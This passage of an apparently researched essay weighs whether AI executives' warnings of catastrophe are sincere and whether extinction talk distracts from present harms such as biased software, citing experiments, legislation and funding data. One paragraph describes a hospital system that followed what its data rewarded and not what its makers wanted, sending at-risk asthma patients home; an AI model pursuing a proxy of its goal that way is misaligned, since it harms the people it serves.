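Anthropic met part of Sacks's challenge in November, when it delayed training its next model by six weeks without waiting for its competitors. The delay might still benefit the company, since a reputation for caution attracts some business customers and recruits. OpenAI did worse on an earlier promise. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. *Fortune* reported the following May that the team responsible had never received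 anything close to that, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

Some employees have risked their own money or careers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and let former staff keep their shares. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, which set off the new debate about regulation. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Even if it was, that would not explain why Kokotajlo risked so much two years earlier. These cases are good evidence that people inside the companies are truly afraid, but they do not prove that the executives, who stayed, are afraid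 too.

### Reassurance and promises of wealth

People who deny the danger also have financial interests. Huang's company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the worry was "becoming a panic". In November 2025 *The New York Times* had counted 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments, though Sacks denied using his government post to enrich himself. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of his financial stake would have to dismiss these reassurances too.

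The sincerity of the reassurances is harder to show through what leaders have sacrificed to give them, because optimism about AI usually helps a technology business. Leaders may also hold views that they don't express publicly. Obsolete cites several people who say that Google's co-founder Larry Page privately thinks superintelligent AI could replace humanity and regards this as the next step in evolution. He reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist".

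Sacks's preferred policy offers a partial test of what companies believe. He wants product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of advance government approval of models. Constantin notes that strict European rules on liability start on 9 December. A company that thinks a catastrophe is practically impossible should be willing to accept full liability for one, since it expects never to pay. Companies that fight such liability may privately be less confident, or may just fear expensive lawsuits over small harms. Liability is a poor safeguard against the largest disasters, though, because a company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage and nobody could sue after human extinction.

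Promises to share AI's wealth give mixed results on the same tests. Altman was interested in a basic income before OpenAI had anything to sell, and he spent his own money on the trial. OpenAI also promised early on to cap investors' profits, but it removed the cap once keeping it could have cost them a great deal. Anthropic has set aside far more for its fund than good publicity normally costs, but it still controls the shares.

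Support for a specific tax on one's own company would be stronger evidence of sincerity than a gift, because the company could not revoke the tax. Altman proposed such a tax in 2021, set at 2.5% of a company's value each year, but OpenAI's paper of April 2026 left open who would pay for its public fund. By then OpenAI was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so Altman's tax would have cost its shareholders many billions a year.

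## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms and inequality?

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied AI's social effects, argued in June 2016 that even sincere warnings about AI can do damage if they draw attention away from people it is already hurting. In *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times, she wrote that warnings from people such as Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars, while companies were building sexism and racism into the software that sorts people and chooses which advertisements they see. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, she said the loudest voices belonged to "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here".

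That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor, gave more examples in the journal *Nature*. Many American judges used software to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged about 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white ones. In Chicago, the police used an algorithm to list people who were likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the list made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo complained that there were no agreed methods for measuring how such systems affect people over time, and they asked governments, foundations and companies to fund that research. Their examples show that researchers were neglecting serious harms, but do not show that fear of superintelligence was the reason.

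Critics made this charge again in 2023. In March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". After the extinction statement in May, the computer scientist Deborah Raji asked, "Is extinction status that necessary for something to be important?" (Vice, *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*). Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Fast Company Middle East that such statements distract from lost jobs, copyright infringement and violations of privacy. AI companies might have to pay for most of these harms.

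In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender added wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software to the list of present harms. They also wrote that language models cannot reason, which is very hard to maintain now that these models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The harms they listed do not depend on that claim, since a face-recognition system does not need to reason to get the wrong person jailed.

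Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the signatories should shut down their data centres if they thought existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, and should put more urgent problems first if they thought the danger was further off. Most signatories probably thought in 2023 that it was further off. By late 2026 several of them no longer did, and Amodei was asking for a slowdown, though not a shutdown.

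People who call the warnings a distraction may mean that the public stops caring about present harms, that funders and legislators neglect them, or that technology leaders talk about catastrophe to produce these effects. Critics rarely explained how this would happen, but *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, did. It argues that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. If enough prominent people worry about extinction, therefore, less time and money remain for everything else.

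### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms.

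| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. Money can go to both problems |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and campaigners also take part | Probably not. Executives already had power | It could |
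| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Evidence suggests that companies use other tactics | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | Evidence points the other way | In principle |

They also rejected the second premise as a general rule, because concern about one danger of AI can make people more interested in the others. But they accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from a model's training data helps with present harms, but someone worried about extinction might consider it useless. They concluded that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

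This is a fair reading of the evidence available at the time, some of which was thin. The paper notes that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic risk. The paper also cites Google's apology for an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. The apology shows that Google responds to embarrassment, but it reveals little about what the company tells legislators. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument carefully, which is easy to do because the paper sets out every step.

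A larger problem is that interest in present harms can grow and still be lower than it would otherwise have been. Suppose a newspaper goes from 100 articles about AI a year to 200, and its articles on bias rise from 40 to 50. Without the excitement about extinction, they might have risen to 80. Swoboda and colleagues cite steady or rising Google searches for AI ethics, which cannot rule out this kind of loss. An experiment can come closer to ruling it out, because it can compare people who read the warnings with people who did not.

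### What readers thought after seeing the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

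Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be due to chance. Participants also thought present harms were considerably more likely than catastrophe.

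One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing 27 hypotheses in that experiment, so one or two would probably have passed the usual statistical test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. That seems right for Americans, but only the second experiment included Britons, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

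The participants read a few headlines once, whereas the public heard about extinction for months in 2023. They also did not have to choose which risks to spend time on. A person can rate biased software as a serious problem in a survey and still spend the evening reading about killer robots. The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". This goes too far, because editors, funders and legislators do have to choose between subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, more reasonably counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas and budgets.

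A later study suggests that talk of extinction may be too weak to dominate public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

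### What legislators worked on

Most legislators have kept working on ordinary harms. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats, and control over workers another 19.5%. The study covers only work, so it does not show how much time those parliaments spent discussing extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by American state committees with research on how people interact with computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers, but the committees paid significantly less attention than the researchers to severe, unlikely scenarios.

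Bills show much the same priorities. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, found that a fifth of the AI bills in American states in 2025 dealt with governments' own use of AI. The next largest groups were consumer protection, with 113 bills, and transparency and labelling, with 91. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reported that the states had passed 109 more AI laws by July 2026, 14 of which regulated companion chatbots. Only Illinois was about to pass a full safety law for the most advanced models.

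Brennen also reports the "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, the harm that Crawford wrote about. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to assess and manage this risk in systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with one focused on notices and disclosure. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, attributes the change to legal and political pressure.

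Some of that pressure came from Musk, whom Crawford had named ten years earlier. His company xAI sued in April to block the Colorado law, and the Trump administration joined the suit, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. The government argued that the law would itself force developers to discriminate by race and sex. Crawford was right that people with power over AI could leave victims of bias without protection, but here they did so by openly opposing the law. Talk of extinction played little part, and the same administration also opposed state safety laws for advanced models.

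Britain is a better example of distraction. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with catastrophic misuse, sudden advances in AI or loss of control. The fourth covered harms to elections, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others. But a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. The institute's new priorities included fraud and child abuse images as well as weapons, so it replaced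 bias partly with other present harms.

It is harder to show that company heads talk about extinction in order to cause such changes. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he was also worried about AI-generated disinformation in the coming election, which he would have had little reason to mention if he wanted senators to forget about present harms. Companies can also use the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculation about the future should not crowd out current problems. Meta later opposed SB 1047, so a focus on the present served its interests.

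### Where the money went

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million in cryptocurrency for work on existential risk from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the money but dates it to 2024. Groups that study present harms work with far smaller sums. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, a five-year grant of $570,000.

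The gap does not show that one cause took money from the other. Buterin gave a similar amount of cryptocurrency to Covid relief in India in the same month as his gift to the institute, so that gift might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI. Funding for work on present harms also grew after the extinction statement. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, including workers' rights and democracy.

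Talk of catastrophe is more likely to draw funding away from work on present harms at a government research council with a fixed budget than among private donors, who can increase their total giving when a new cause appeals to them. A study of how such councils have divided their AI grants since 2022 would be better evidence than another survey of the public.

### Shared causes and scarce time

Many researchers reply that present harms and the feared catastrophes have the same causes. Crawford and Calo described a system that predicted which hospital patients with pneumonia would develop complications. It recommended that doctors send patients with asthma home, although they were in great danger. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the system classed them as low risk. This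 present harm arose because the system did what its data rewarded instead of what its makers wanted. Russell fears the same kind of failure on a larger scale.

Other shared causes are commercial. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that both camps worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. Lazar and colleagues think the greatest danger comes from people who use technology to gather wealth and power, and want institutions that reduce today's risks and can also handle later ones. For instance, outside evaluators with access to a company's models could test them for both racial bias and the ability to build a weapon. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms can make an existential catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI-generated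 lies destroyed trust in health officials, a government would find it harder to stop a deadly pandemic.

The remedies do not always overlap, though. Richards and colleagues point out that a ban on publishing powerful models might help to prevent an uncontrollable AI, but would also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with the largest companies. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if "AI safety" covers only future catastrophes, funders will put projects on present harms last and officials will not consult the experts on them. The definition used by a new institute or grant programme may therefore affect present harms more than alarming headlines do.

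Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. Someone who thinks this practically impossible will see time spent on it as wasted, while someone who gives it a 10% chance may see biased loan decisions as the distraction. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* took the first view. Price and Connelly replied in *Nature and the machines* that the journal had not considered what would happen if it was wrong. Their objection is reasonable, but it leaves open how much attention a small risk deserves. Ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* add that fear of disaster hides AI's benefits, such as help for radiologists. Zuckerberg made the same complaint in 2017.

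### How leaders rank inequality

Both sides of this argument are concerned with inequality. When Crawford used the word in 2016, she mostly meant that machines treat some groups worse than others. Hanna and Bender described employers who are already reducing incomes by laying people off and rehiring them at lower pay to correct AI output. Hawking was thinking of a future in which the owners of machines keep nearly everything. If nobody could ever take it from them or remove them from power, that future might even meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues exclude this possibility by using "existential risk" to mean extinction, which makes the two camps look further apart than they need to be.

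Leaders who warn about catastrophe as well as present harms and inequality rank these dangers differently. Gates has mostly ranked them by how soon he expects them, as he did on Reddit in 2015. In July 2023, two months after signing the extinction statement, he set superintelligence aside in a blog post and wrote about deepfakes, lost jobs and bias. Musk ranks the dangers furthest apart. He has called AI an existential threat since 2014 but expects it to end poverty almost by itself.

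In his January 2026 essay, Amodei discusses loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and the seizure of power before jobs and the concentration of wealth. He may have chosen that order for convenience, so the remedies he proposed in June are better evidence of his priorities. He would let the government block a model over dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discriminating or putting millions of people out of work. Workers who lost their jobs would get money instead. The difference is reasonable because a government can compensate people for lost wages afterwards but not for extinction, but money is a much poorer remedy for a defendant who spends months in jail because of a biased score.
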